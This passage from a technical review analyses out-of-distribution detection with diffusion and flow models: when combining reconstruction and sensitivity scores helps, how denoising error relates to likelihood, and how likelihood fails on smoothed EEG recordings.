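The second term is the gain over sensitivity alone. It is zero when Δ_R = ρΔ_J, where the reconstruction score adds only what its correlation with sensitivity already implies. DUO doesn't allow negative weights, so combining the two scores beats using either alone only if Δ_R > ρΔ_J and Δ_J > ρΔ_R.

For example, let Δ_J = 1 and Δ_R = 0.5. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variances, their AUCs are 0.76 and 0.64. With a correlation of 0.5, combining them gains nothing. With a correlation of 0, the best combination has an AUC of 0.79. With a correlation of −0.3, the AUC rises to 0.82 because random variation in one score partly cancels variation in the other.

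On the benchmark, combining reconstruction with sensitivity improves on sensitivity alone for ten of the twelve pairs. The exceptions are the two CIFAR datasets against SVHN. For CIFAR-100, combining them lowers the AUC from 0.899 to 0.839, which the condition explains. Under the same normal approximation, reconstruction's AUC of 0.122 corresponds to Δ_R = −1.65, and sensitivity's AUC of 0.899 corresponds to Δ_J = 1.80. The correlation ρ is −0.367, so ρΔ_J is −0.66. Because Δ_R is below ρΔ_J, any positive weight on reconstruction lowers the AUC.

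DUO nevertheless gives reconstruction a weight of 0.318 in this case. The true Δ_R is unknown without OOD data, so Javid and colleagues estimate it from the rotated and flipped images. These images are slightly harder to denoise than the originals, whereas house numbers are much easier. The approximation itself is decent, with a mean error of about 0.037 in the predicted AUC over 14 pairs.

The stand-in images also limit how well the layer and noise levels can be chosen. When Javid and colleagues chose them using real OOD images, mostly faces, DUO's average increased from 0.897 to 0.920. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100 against faces, where the AUC rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The selection images were separate from the test images but came from the same face dataset, so the higher figures don't apply to a user who has no OOD examples.

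### Evidence in favour of likelihood

Li and colleagues report that improving a diffusion model's likelihood gave better results than earlier work in OOD detection, density estimation and lossless compression. Their cascaded model generates an image in stages, from coarse to fine. Most cascades don't give a usable likelihood, because computing it would require integrating over every possible set of intermediate images. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the image with a wavelet transform or a Laplacian pyramid. Both separate coarse structure from detail without changing volumes, so the joint density of the pieces equals the density of the image.

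Le Lan and Dinh showed that re-encoding data can reorder its densities, but a volume-preserving transform leaves every density unchanged, so any improvement from using one must come from what the network learns. Li and colleagues suggest one reason for the improvement. They prove that training their model minimises an upper bound on a sum of earth mover's distances, which reflect perceived similarity between images better than squared pixel distances do. Their result is good evidence that a diffusion likelihood's performance depends on the model, and another reason not to treat 0.584 as typical. Testing whether likelihood beats denoising error is a separate matter and requires both scores from one trained network.

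In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how closely denoising error agrees with NLL. They trained a diffusion model on a mixture of four Gaussians and found a correlation of 0.97 between its denoising error and the true NLL at 10,000 points spread evenly over the space. The correlation was 0.78 on data from a simulated running robot, where a detector has to recognise unfamiliar actions. The true density of that data is unknown, so they used the NLL of a separate VAE, which they consider only a rough approximation.

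Denoising error and NLL can correlate highly over evenly spread points even if they disagree close to the data or in the gaps between clusters. Most such points are far from the data, where both scores are large, and these points can dominate the correlation. Agreement also doesn't mean that either score works. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the correlation is exactly 1, and both scores are inverted.

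The robot experiments also used OOD data that suit a denoising error. Wang and colleagues made unfamiliar actions by adding random noise to real ones, and the AUC rose from 0.964 to 1.000 as they added more noise. All of these inputs are more irregular than the training data. The two scores can't agree as closely on images. With CelebA as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, plain error had an AUC of 0.996 and the NLL had an AUC of 0.507. These values would be close if the two scores ranked the images in nearly the same order.

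### Likelihood on brain recordings

The bias towards simple inputs also appears outside images. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested likelihood on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model, on two-second segments from 19 electrodes and computed the likelihood from the flow equation in 100 steps. They made OOD data by altering the test segments, for example by filtering out high frequencies or shuffling the electrodes, so each OOD segment has an in-distribution counterpart that differs only in the alteration.

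The table gives AUCs for recordings from Temple University Hospital. Typicality is the distance between a segment's NLL and the average NLL, as in the section on flows.

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Remove frequencies above 45 Hz | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Remove frequencies above 30 Hz | 0.246 | 0.649 |
| Remove frequencies above 15 Hz | 0.016 | 0.975 |
| Wrong sampling rate (200 Hz instead of 100) | 0.143 | 0.816 |
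| Remove frequencies below 8 Hz | 0.367 | 0.546 |
| Shuffle all electrodes | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Measure voltages relative to one electrode | 0.950 | 0.937 |

Alterations that smooth the signal wrongly make segments more likely, and the effect grows with the amount of smoothing. Alterations that break the normal relationships between electrodes make segments less likely, as they should. A second hospital's recordings gave the same pattern, with AUCs from 0.007 to 0.992. The average AUC over all fifteen alterations of the Temple data is 0.52, so an average close to chance can result from nearly perfect separation in opposite directions.

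Bomatter and Gouk found that the segments with the highest likelihood were completely flat. More training data didn't correct the problem, and when the sampling rate was wrong, the likelihood's AUC fell as the training set grew. Typicality fixes the smoothing cases but does somewhat worse on the others, much as it does for images.

A third score from the same model did better than both. It measures whether the recording looks like a Gaussian sample after the flow equation maps it back to noise. Its AUC was 0.990 for the strongest smoothing and 0.942 for the shuffled electrodes, and its lowest AUC on any alteration was 0.604. Bomatter and Gouk didn't test a denoising error. The decomposition suggests this error could also be inverted on smoothed signals, since they are probably easier to denoise, but the mismatch term might be large enough to prevent this.
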